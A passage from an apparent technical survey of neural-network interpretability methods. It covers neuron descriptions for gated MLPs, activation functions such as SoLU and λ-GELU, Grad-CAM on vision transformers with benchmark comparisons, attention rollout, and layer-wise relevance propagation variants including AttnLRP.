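| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually weak |
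| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually weak |

A description based on a neuron's strong activations can get the direction of its effect wrong when the activation is weak. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, and whose multiplier and output weights both correspond to the word "review". When the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens whatever tendency towards or against "review" is already in the residual stream. When the model weakly predicts something other than a verb, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron counteracts that tendency.

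GLUScope, the tool by Gerstner and Schütze that separates the four combinations, makes such cases visible. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data. For every neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred and stored the 16 texts with the most extreme values for each combination.

One of their examples is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its output weights point almost exactly in the direction that makes the model predict "again", while its two sets of input weights point the opposite way. In 67.7 percent of cases the gate (g) was positive and the multiplier (u) was negative, so the neuron was pushing the model away from "again". The two sets of input weights are so similar that one would instead expect g and u to have the same sign most of the time, giving positive activations.

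The texts for that combination have a loose pattern, in which the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When both readings are positive, there is no obvious pattern. The strongest activation occurs on "door" before "often", and the next strongest on the end of "volcanoes" before "body". The clearest pattern appears when both readings are negative, which happens 17.34 percent of the time. Here "again" is often the next word or at least a plausible one, for instance after "once". This is because of the weights. If the residual stream already points towards "again", both readings are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds more of "again".

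A list of top positive activations would miss this pattern. The neuron's activation never exceeds 1.58 when both readings are negative, but it reaches 3.48 when both are positive. Both cases produce positive activations, so the stronger one would fill the list. A second list for the most negative activations would not help, because it would fill with cases where only the multiplier is negative, which go down to −5.12.

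On the 0–10 scale, the maximum of 3.48 would become 10, and the strongest "again" case would fall between 4 and 5. The neuron's most extreme response, −5.12, would become 0, as would every other activation in the most frequent combination. A language model given these numbers would describe the neuron as off most of the time.

Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because it illustrates the point well, and they do not report how many others behave like it. In three of its four combinations, the texts are hard to relate to the neuron's weights. Separating the signs prevents strong activations in one combination from hiding weaker ones in another, but, as here, it does not always make a neuron easy to describe.

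### Separate descriptions for positive and negative activations

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, produced the largest set of neuron descriptions for a gated model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* covers all 458,752 MLP neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, for about 4.6 cents per neuron. Because gated neurons can have strongly negative activations, the team collected the passages with the most positive and most negative activations separately and wrote a description for each set. The descriptions therefore take account of the sign of the activation, but not of the signs of the two readings.

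Their method builds on that of Bills and colleagues. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini generates 25 descriptions of a neuron from 10 to 20 passages. A second model predicts the neuron's activations from each description, and the method keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions averaged a correlation of 0.61 on new passages. Descriptions by a human expert, who could also use the scores to revise them, averaged 0.55. Bills and colleagues had reported an average of 0.151, but for a different model and different text.

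Separating positive from negative activations recovers information. One neuron has its most negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra". A description based only on positive values would leave out the Pacific Northwest. Because the sign of a gated neuron's activations is arbitrary, chance would determine which half a positive-only tool described.

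However, each list still mixes two of the four sign combinations, and the stronger one dominates. For the OLMo neuron above, this method would select positive passages from activations near 3.48 and negative passages from activations near −5.12, and the "again" pattern would appear in neither list.

The scores would not reveal the omission, because Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 top-activating passages and 5 random ones, so a pattern that occurs only among weaker activations hardly affects the correlation. They acknowledge that their descriptions do not cover a neuron's full behaviour, and they sometimes found that the model behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the top of the range. A simple remedy would be to record g and u along with their product, since the model already computes both. One could then draw passages from each of the four combinations,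 as GLUScope does, and score the descriptions separately for each.

### Changing the model to suit the tool

The remedies so far all adapt the tool to the model. Another approach is to build a model whose neurons are easier to describe by their top-activating examples. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the study by Bills and colleagues, reports that training models with different activation functions raised the scores of GPT-4's explanations.

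Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had designed an activation function for this purpose, in *Softmax Linear Units*. For the vector x of a layer's pre-activations, it is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the entries of x into positive shares that add up to one, and the dot multiplies entry by entry. A neuron keeps most of its value if it is well ahead of the others, and loses most of it otherwise. With four neurons, the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). But (4, 4, 4, 4) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), because the neurons share the total between them. The function thereby discourages a model from spreading a concept thinly over many neurons.

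With SoLU, the share of neurons with a readily apparent meaning rose from about 35 to about 60 percent in blind ratings of top-activating text. SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text, so Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after it, which restored performance. They recognised that the LayerNorm could partly defeat SoLU's purpose, because it can enlarge activations that SoLU has made small.

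SoLU turns the pre-activations (0.4, 0, 0, 0) into about (0.13, 0, 0, 0), nearly 30 times smaller than its output for (4, 0, 0, 0). After LayerNorm, without its learned multipliers and offsets, both become (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The next layer therefore receives the same vector in both cases, although the first would rank far below the second by SoLU output. This means the model can still use patterns of weak activations, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read by hiding others. Ratings based on top-activating text cannot detect such hidden features, because their activations do not rank near the top.

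λ-GELU, the activation function that Pérez-Corral and colleagues proposed in 2026, aims at compatibility with tools built for ReLU. It adds one parameter to GELU:

f(x) = x · Φ(λx)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary GELU. As λ grows, the curve bends more sharply at zero and approaches ReLU. Substituting z = λx gives f = (1/λ) · zΦ(z), so the lowest possible output is −0.17/λ, or −0.017 when λ is 10. Pérez-Corral and colleagues increase λ gradually so that the network can adapt before ReLU replaces the function. The findings of Kong and colleagues suggest that a gradual change is preferable because a model that has learned to use its negative range loses some of its abilities when that range is removed all at once.

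In a gated neuron, a ReLU gate would eliminate both combinations with a negative gate. The activation could still be negative, because u can be, but separate lists of positive and negative examples would each cover only one combination of signs. The lists would still leave out weaker activations, as they do in ResNet-50. They would also describe the modified model, whose neurons may have taken on different roles during the extra training.

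## Averaging gradients to make class heatmaps on vision transformers

Class heatmaps show which parts of an image raised a model's score for a class such as "dog", whereas top-activating examples relate a neuron only to its inputs. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, averages gradients over the grid positions in a convolutional network. A vision transformer has no such grid, so researchers have to arrange its tokens into one before they can apply Grad-CAM.

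### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions, and y the score of the chosen class before the softmax. The method computes the gradient of y with respect to every activation, then averages it over positions to get one weight per channel:

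αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each channel's grid by its weight, adds up the channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 × 14 for the image classifier VGG-16, which the tool enlarges and lays over the image.

The last step is a form of clipping. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative positions probably belong to other classes, and found that the heatmaps located objects less well without this step. However, clipping makes a position with strong evidence against the class look the same as one with no effect.

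Averaging the gradient makes sense for a network that itself averages over positions. Such a network computes its class score, apart from a constant, as

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The gradient with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ is then wₖ/Z at every position, so averaging over positions loses no information. Before clipping, the heatmap's values add up exactly to y. The older method, class activation mapping (CAM), was limited to networks of this design, which include ResNet-50. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmaps as CAM on these networks and also runs on networks that do not average.

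### What the average discards

Suppose a network has one channel and two positions, and computes the score y = A₁ − A₂. With activations of 3 and 1, the score is 2. The gradient is +1 at the first position and −1 at the second. Grad-CAM weights the channel by the average gradient, which is zero, so the heatmap is blank even though the channel determines the entire score.

This can happen in a network that gives each position its own weights, but not in one that averages over positions. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) therefore introduces HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels. In the example, this gives 3 and −1, which add up to the score. The paper proves that HiResCAM shows exactly what each position contributes if the last convolutional layer feeds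 directly into a single fully connected layer.

Draelos and Carin trained two image classifiers of this kind to measure how far Grad-CAM's heatmaps depart from these contributions. The average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network, while HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition. On these networks, Grad-CAM's less accurate heatmaps still looked more convincing. For most classes, people who compared the two methods' heatmaps side by side judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines.

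Draelos and Carin conclude that a heatmap's overlap with the object cannot show whether the explanation is correct. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and scores badly on overlap with the train. This objection applies to most of the evidence about Grad-CAM on vision transformers, which comes from measures of overlap.

### Moving Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

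ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and adds a class token. Applying Grad-CAM involves taking the 197 token vectors at some layer, dropping the class token, and arranging the remaining vectors in a 14 × 14 grid. Each entry of the vector is then treated as a channel. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, the handbook page of a popular library, does this conversion in three lines of code for a model with 144 patches.

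Reshaping puts the patches back in their original order, but after several layers of attention, some of the information in a bright cell's vector may have come from elsewhere in the image.

Clipping also has a different meaning in vision transformers. In a ReLU network, activations are never negative, so a channel with a negative weight can only lower a position's total. Token vectors can have negative entries, and an entry of −2 with a weight of −1 adds 2 to the total. The positive values that remain after clipping can therefore come partly from entries whose increase would lower the class score.

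One must also choose where to read the vectors. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each transformer block, including the normalised vectors before attention, the attention weights and the output of the MLP. The channel weights can come from the patches' average gradient or from the class token's gradient alone. Across the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16, these choices give 144 versions of Grad-CAM. On a photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like inverted maps of the dog.

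Few papers say which version they used. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers:

| What the paper cited for its method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| An adaptation to transformers that it explained or explicitly followed | 26 |
| Work on transformers, without saying whether it used that method | 18 |
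| Only a code library | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

The sample covers a limited set of venues with freely available papers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But the omission is serious wherever it occurs, because a researcher can try several layers and publish the heatmap that looks best. That amounts to choosing heatmaps by how much they overlap the object, a criterion Draelos and Carin reject.

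### Why the last patch tokens have no gradient

On a convolutional network, the last layer before the classifier is the usual choice. On a vision transformer that classifies from its class token, this choice fails. If z₀ is the class token's vector after the last block and zᵢ is the vector of patch i, the class score is

y = w · LayerNorm(z₀) + b

No zᵢ appears in this formula, so ∂y/∂zᵢ = 0 for every patch. All the channel weights are then zero and the heatmap is blank. The patch gradients are also zero at every other point after the last attention layer, because the MLP and normalisation layers process each token separately, so the patches can no longer affect the class token.

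The same gap affects training. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that the other tokens in the last layer remain untrained because the loss depends only on the class token. Even if one obtained a heatmap from these tokens' vectors, it would describe something that training had not organised.

Pytorch-grad-cam, the standard library for these heatmaps, avoids the problem by reading the vectors at the output of the last block's first normalisation layer, just before attention. Each patch can still affect the class token at that point, so the gradients are generally not zero.

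Taking the channel weights from the class token's gradient also avoids a blank heatmap, but at the end of the last block it produces a misleading one, which users are less likely to recognise as a failure. This method multiplies the class token's gradient by patch vectors that the classifier doesn't use. Replacing those vectors with random numbers would completely change the heatmap without changing the prediction.

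Even at the recommended layer, averaging discards part of the gradient. A patch affects the class token in two ways: its value determines what it passes on, and its key determines how much attention it receives. Let aᵢ be the attention that the class token pays to token i in one head, and sᵢ the match between query and key that determines it. Let uᵢ be the rate at which more attention to token i would raise the class score, and ū the average of all the uᵢ, weighted by attention. The derivative of the softmax then gives

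∂y/∂sᵢ = aᵢ · (uᵢ − ū)

The gradients with respect to the matches sum to exactly zero over all tokens, because any attention one token gains is lost by the others. If the class token divides its attention equally between two patches with u = 1 and u = −1, the gradients are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel as in the two-position example. Every match depends on its token's vector through the same weights, so the part of the gradient that passes through the keys also cancels when averaged over all tokens. Dropping the class token from the average leaves only the amount that token would have cancelled. Grad-CAM's channel weights therefore mostly reflect what the patches pass on, and contain little information about how they attract attention.

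HiResCAM doesn't average gradients, so it would keep the information that averaging discards. However, its guarantee doesn't cover vectors that still have to pass through attention and an MLP.

### Thirteen methods on eight image models

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared attribution methods across architectures by running 13 of them on eight trained image classifiers, always with the same 1,000 images and the predicted class as the target. Two of the methods, attention rollout and AttnLRP, use a transformer's attention and could be run only on ViT-B/16. The other 11 ran on all eight models.

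One of their measures is the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object. Another is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. The results for Grad-CAM and two other methods were:

| Model | Design | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, share in outline |
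|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced set of tokens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and transformer combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
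| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random heatmap | | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

(VarGrad adds noise to the image many times and measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a cheaper calculation.)

Grad-CAM transferred well to several of these models. Its pointing score was the highest of all 13 methods on ViT-B/16 and perfect on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2. It took about 26 milliseconds per image. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image after another, took 11 seconds and did worse on most of the models. Grad-CAM's result on Swin-B fits its original assumption that the model averages its final positions before classifying. ViT-B/16 does not average them, so Grad-CAM's high score there shows that a method can locate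 objects well even when its derivation no longer applies.

Grad-CAM's clear failures were on the two EfficientViT models. On the larger one, B2, it did worse than a random point. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.92 on both, so the models probably do respond to the object. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information over all positions. To support this, they report that on 20 images the strength of the final activations varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B. But attention in ViT-B/16 also connects every position with every other, and Grad-CAM worked there, so spreading alone doesn't explain the failures.

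The eight models range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Because Nishankar and colleagues did not match them by size, they draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures. They also tested only one plain vision transformer and one convolutional network.

They tested whether the ranking of methods carries over between models by computing the rank correlation of the pointing scores for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that two models rank the methods identically, and a correlation near 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The mean was 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Part of this disagreement may be noise, because eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50 and a few images could change their order. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to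 0.55 is too large to be explained by noise.

### What the scores measure

The perfect pointing scores are less impressive than they look because the objects are mostly large and central, with boxes that cover 59 percent of the image on average. A random point would hit the box about 60 percent of the time, and a method that always pointed to the middle would do better. The score also depends only on the brightest point in the heatmap.

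On the three models where Grad-CAM's pointing score was 1.00, 51% to 60% of the heatmap's brightness lay inside the object's exact outline. By this second measure, which Nishankar and colleagues computed for only six methods, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. They conclude that much of Grad-CAM's apparent dominance came from the choice of metric.

However, the two scores are on different scales. One counts hits and the other measures the share of brightness inside the object's outline, so a drop from 1.00 to 0.51 does not mean that half the hits were false. A random heatmap would score only 0.18 on the second measure. Grad-CAM also starts from a 7 × 7 grid on most of these models, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and brightness spills over the edge of the object even when the right cells are bright. It still scored highest on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S by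 the second, stricter measure, but did badly on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures.

Before scoring a heatmap, the benchmark takes the absolute value of every entry and rescales the map so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A map with the values 4, −5 and 0 becomes 0.8, 1 and 0, so its brightest point now marks the strongest evidence against the class. This step can move the peak for methods with signed output, such as integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. It cannot move the peak for Grad-CAM, which has already set its negative values to zero. Differences between the two methods' scores may therefore partly reflect whether negative values were made positive or set to zero.

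Rescaling also removes the overall strength of a heatmap. The values 0.001 and 0.002 become 0 and 1, as do 10 and 20. If the gradients have almost vanished, the rescaled map can still look normal.

None of these localisation scores resolves Draelos and Carin's objection, since a model may rely on the background. Nishankar and colleagues also tested faithfulness by changing parts of the image and checking whether the class score changed more where the heatmap was brighter. Their first measure did not separate the methods, whose averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. They used 20 rounds of changes per image instead of the software's default of 100, so more rounds might separate the methods better.

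The second measure gave larger differences, which contradict the localisation results. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, but 0.149 and 0.114 on the two EfficientViT models. By this measure, Grad-CAM works better on the models where it misses the object than on some where it finds the object almost every time. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so this is weak evidence. Still, the benchmark does not establish that the well-placed heatmaps on transformers show what the models used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that they have no standard evaluation.

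### Why Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ · max(0, ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that leaving out the complicated coefficients c gives much the same result. In the example with gradients of +1 and −1, averaging only the positive gradients gives the channel a weight of 0.5 instead of zero. But both positions receive this weight, so the second position appears as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it.

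The coefficients matter a great deal on ViT-B/16. For one channel, with D₂ and D₃ the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to the activation at a position, and S the sum of the channel's activations over all positions, the coefficient there is

c = D₂ / (2D₂ + S · D₃)

The denominator can come close to zero, which makes c very large. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to this division. They argue that terms of opposite sign can cancel in the denominator when attention connects all positions, but that attention within windows keeps the denominator away from zero.

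The sign of the activations is probably part of the explanation. Pytorch-grad-cam replaces D₂ and D₃ with the square and cube of the gradient g, which turns the denominator into g² · (2 + S · g). In a ReLU network S is never negative, so for a positive gradient the denominator is at least 2g². In a transformer S can be negative, and with S = −4 and g = 0.5 the denominator is zero. The sign cannot be the whole explanation, because Swin-B's final activations can also be negative and Grad-CAM++ works well there.

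Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each heatmap changed when the image changed slightly, with higher scores for less stable methods. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.27 and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. Both methods scored about 0.2 on Swin-B.

These averages come from a single random seed and three altered copies of each image, and a few extreme cases dominate some of them. In a second run on 100 images, with simpler code, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03 on ViT-B/16, but a mean of 18.1 and a worst case of 523. On MaxViT-S, it produced no usable heatmap for 78 of the 100 images. The two methods ranked in the same order on ViT-B/16 in both runs, but Grad-CAM's score fell from 1.94 to 0.27, which Nishankar and colleagues attribute to the choice of code and layer.

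## Averaging attention heads and propagating relevance backwards

Grad-CAM reads activations and gradients at a single layer, so it misses whatever attention mixed in earlier layers. Two other families of methods trace credit through all the layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it layer by layer until it reaches the input. Researchers designed rollout for transformers, but it ignores much of what a transformer block does. LRP dates from 2015, and its early forms assumed ReLU networks, so applying it to transformers required new rules.

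### Attention rollout

Because each layer mixes tokens, attention to a token in a deep layer is no longer attention to the word it started as. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace attention back to the input words. It averages the attention weights of all heads in layer l into one matrix Wₗ, whose row i lists how much attention token i pays to each token. It then adds the identity matrix I, which represents the skip connection, and halves the sum so that every row still adds up to one:

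Aₗ = 0.5 · Wₗ + 0.5 · I

The product A_L · … · A₂ · A₁ gives each input token's share in each final token. For a classifier, the class token's row serves as the explanation.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation with input gradients improved less, from 0.46 to 0.54. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

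### What rollout leaves out

Suppose a layer has two heads. In the first, the class token attends only to token A, whose value vector is (4, 0). In the second, it attends only to token B, whose value vector is (0, 0). Averaging the heads gives A and B half the attention each, although only A contributed anything. Rollout also ignores the signs of the values. If a head divides its attention equally between tokens with the values (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the values cancel and the head adds nothing, but rollout credits both tokens.

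Rollout also leaves out the MLP and fixes the skip connection's share at one half. In a 12-layer model, the path that uses only skip connections therefore gets 0.5¹², or 1/4,096, of the total weight. If the share were two thirds, the path would get about 1/130.

Rollout gives the same heatmap for every class because it doesn't use class scores. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it gives one heatmap for both. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout's pointing score on ViT-B/16 was 0.64, barely above that of a random heatmap.

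In language models that generate text, tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the start of the text unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model with image input and instead found large artefacts at the last two image patches. It suggested the same restriction as a possible cause.

Researchers still use rollout, sometimes making narrower claims for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "influence" as what the rollout matrices encode, not as the exact evolution of the model's hidden states. This definition is defensible, but influence in this sense no longer explains a prediction.

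### Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors

One can recover part of this information from the attention formula itself. A head's output for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone.

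This changed the interpretation of an earlier finding that BERT attends heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, even though changing those attention weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences and found that separator tokens, class tokens and punctuation received large weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. Rollout would count the separator as a major source of information because of the same attention weights.

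The method also did better on word alignment, a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match English words with their German counterparts. Switching from weights to lengths lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 in the best layer, and from 68.5 to 60.4 on average over layers.

For a layer with several heads, the method adds each token's vectors across heads before measuring the length of the sum, so opposite contributions from the same token can cancel. This doesn't happen between different tokens, so two tokens that contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each score 3, although their sum is zero.

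### Extending the analysis to the MLP

When a token's vector reaches the MLP, it is a sum of contributions from many tokens, and the MLP can strengthen some and weaken others. The MLP's output is hard to divide among those tokens because GELU(a + b) is not GELU(a) + GELU(b). *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) solved this with integrated gradients, using a baseline of zero in place of the blank image used for image models.

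The activation function depends only on the total s of the tokens' contributions to the pre-activation, so the integral has a simple solution. A contribution c becomes

c · GELU(s) / s = c · Φ(s)

Contributions of 2 and −3, for example, give s = −1 and an output of −0.159. The method assigns 0.317 to the first token and −0.476 to the second, which add up to the output. With ReLU, both would get zero. This decomposition therefore needs no clipping and keeps the information in negative pre-activations.

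Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured each component's effect as one minus the rank correlation between the token-to-token maps before and after it. The MLP's effect averaged 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, so leaving it out loses something. But the skip connection and normalisation layer that follow undid much of the change. In most layers, the skip connection's vector was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. They had earlier found a similar imbalance around attention, which counts against rollout's equal split between attention and the skip connection. The normalisation multipliers also tended to shrink the few dimensions in which the MLP's output was largest. When they ignored the 1 percent of dimensions with the smallest multipliers, the MLP's effect fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. A map that includes the MLP but stops before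 these later components probably overstates the MLP's effect.

### LRP and its conservation property

LRP works backwards from the score of one class or word. If a layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ and output j has already received relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives input i

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 and the relevance to be shared is 4, they get 3 and 1. The shares for each output add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This conservation property means that the final scores add up to the model's output, and that one can read each score as a part of the prediction.

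In ReLU networks, a common variant counts only positive weights. Since the activations are not negative either, every share lies between 0 and 1. When contributions can be negative, shares can fall outside this range. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is divided into 30 and −29. These scores still add up to 1, but each is far larger in size than the relevance being divided. Implementations therefore add a small number to the sum of the contributions before dividing by it. If this number were as large as 0.1, the scores would be 15 and −14.5, and half the relevance would be lost.

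Other operations break conservation outright. Where LRP has no special rule, the natural default is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient with respect to it. This agrees with the basic rule for ReLU and for linear layers without offsets, but not for the following operations:

| Operation | Inputs | Output to explain | Sum of Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
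| GELU | −0.75 | −0.17 | about 0 |
| Product of two activations | 2 and 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Softmax, first output | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| LayerNorm, first output | 3, 1, −1 and −3 | 1.34 | about 0 |

At GELU's minimum, the gradient is zero but the output is not. For a product, the scores count the result once for each factor. Softmax turns inputs of 0 and 0 into 0.5 and 0.5, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. LayerNorm's output does not depend on the overall size of its input, so the scores must cancel out; in the example they are 0.40, −0.18, 0.04 and −0.27. A heatmap of these scores would still look normal, with a brightest point.

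### Keeping only the positive relevance

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) offered an early fix by combining LRP with rollout. To allow for GELU's negative activations, it changed LRP's rule to keep every contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ that is not negative. This is better than clipping the activations, which would discard the +2 contributed by an activation of −1 with a weight of −2. At skip connections and matrix products, the method rescales the relevance so that the total stays constant and neither input receives more than that total.

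For each attention matrix, the method then multiplies the relevance R entry by entry by the gradient ∇A of the class score, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and adds the identity:

Āₗ = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ R)

As in rollout, the explanation is the product of these matrices. It depends on the class, and heads with no effect on the class score no longer count. But clipping removes evidence against the class before the heads are averaged. If one of two heads has +1 for a token and the other has −1, the token gets 0.5 instead of zero.

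Chefer and colleagues later dropped the LRP part and used only the positive part of the product of attention and gradient. This simpler version ranks tokens well in some tests, but it doesn't distinguish tokens that counted against the prediction from tokens that had no effect.

### Conservative propagation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the loss of conservation to attention heads and LayerNorm. They fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants during the backward pass and applying Gradient × Input to everything else. In most software this takes one extra command at each place. In the LayerNorm example, the scores become 1.01, −0.11, 0.11 and 0.34. They add up to 1.34 apart from rounding, and the last one has changed sign.

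To test the rankings, Ali and colleagues began with a text made only of placeholders and restored the words in order of relevance. The score is the average probability of the correct class along the way. For handwritten digits (MNIST), they restored patches of the image:

| Method | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.324 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
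| Positive attention × gradient | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| With constant normalisation scale | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| With both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Nearly all the improvement on the reviews came from the normalisation layers. On the digits, the sum of the Gradient × Input scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output, yet the scores ranked inputs nearly as well as the repaired method did. A good ranking therefore does not require conservation, and tests that only rank inputs can miss a complete failure of conservation.

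Treating attention weights as constants sends all the relevance through the value vectors and none through the queries and keys, so a token that only influences where another token attends gets no credit for it. The method also had no rule of its own for GELU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations left out the MLP's activation layer and describes the usual remedy, an identity rule that passes each neuron's relevance unchanged from its output to its pre-activation. Apart from offsets, this rule divides GELU's output among the tokens exactly as the integrated gradients of Kobayashi and colleagues do.

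### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restored the path through the queries and keys. They kept the constant normalisation scale, used the identity rule for activation functions, and added two rules for attention. The bilinear rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so the product of 2 and 3 gives 3 to each. For attention weights A, values V and outputs O, the weight Aⱼᵢ receives

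R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ)

apart from the small stabilising number in the denominator. The softmax rule passes relevance from the outputs s to the inputs x:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

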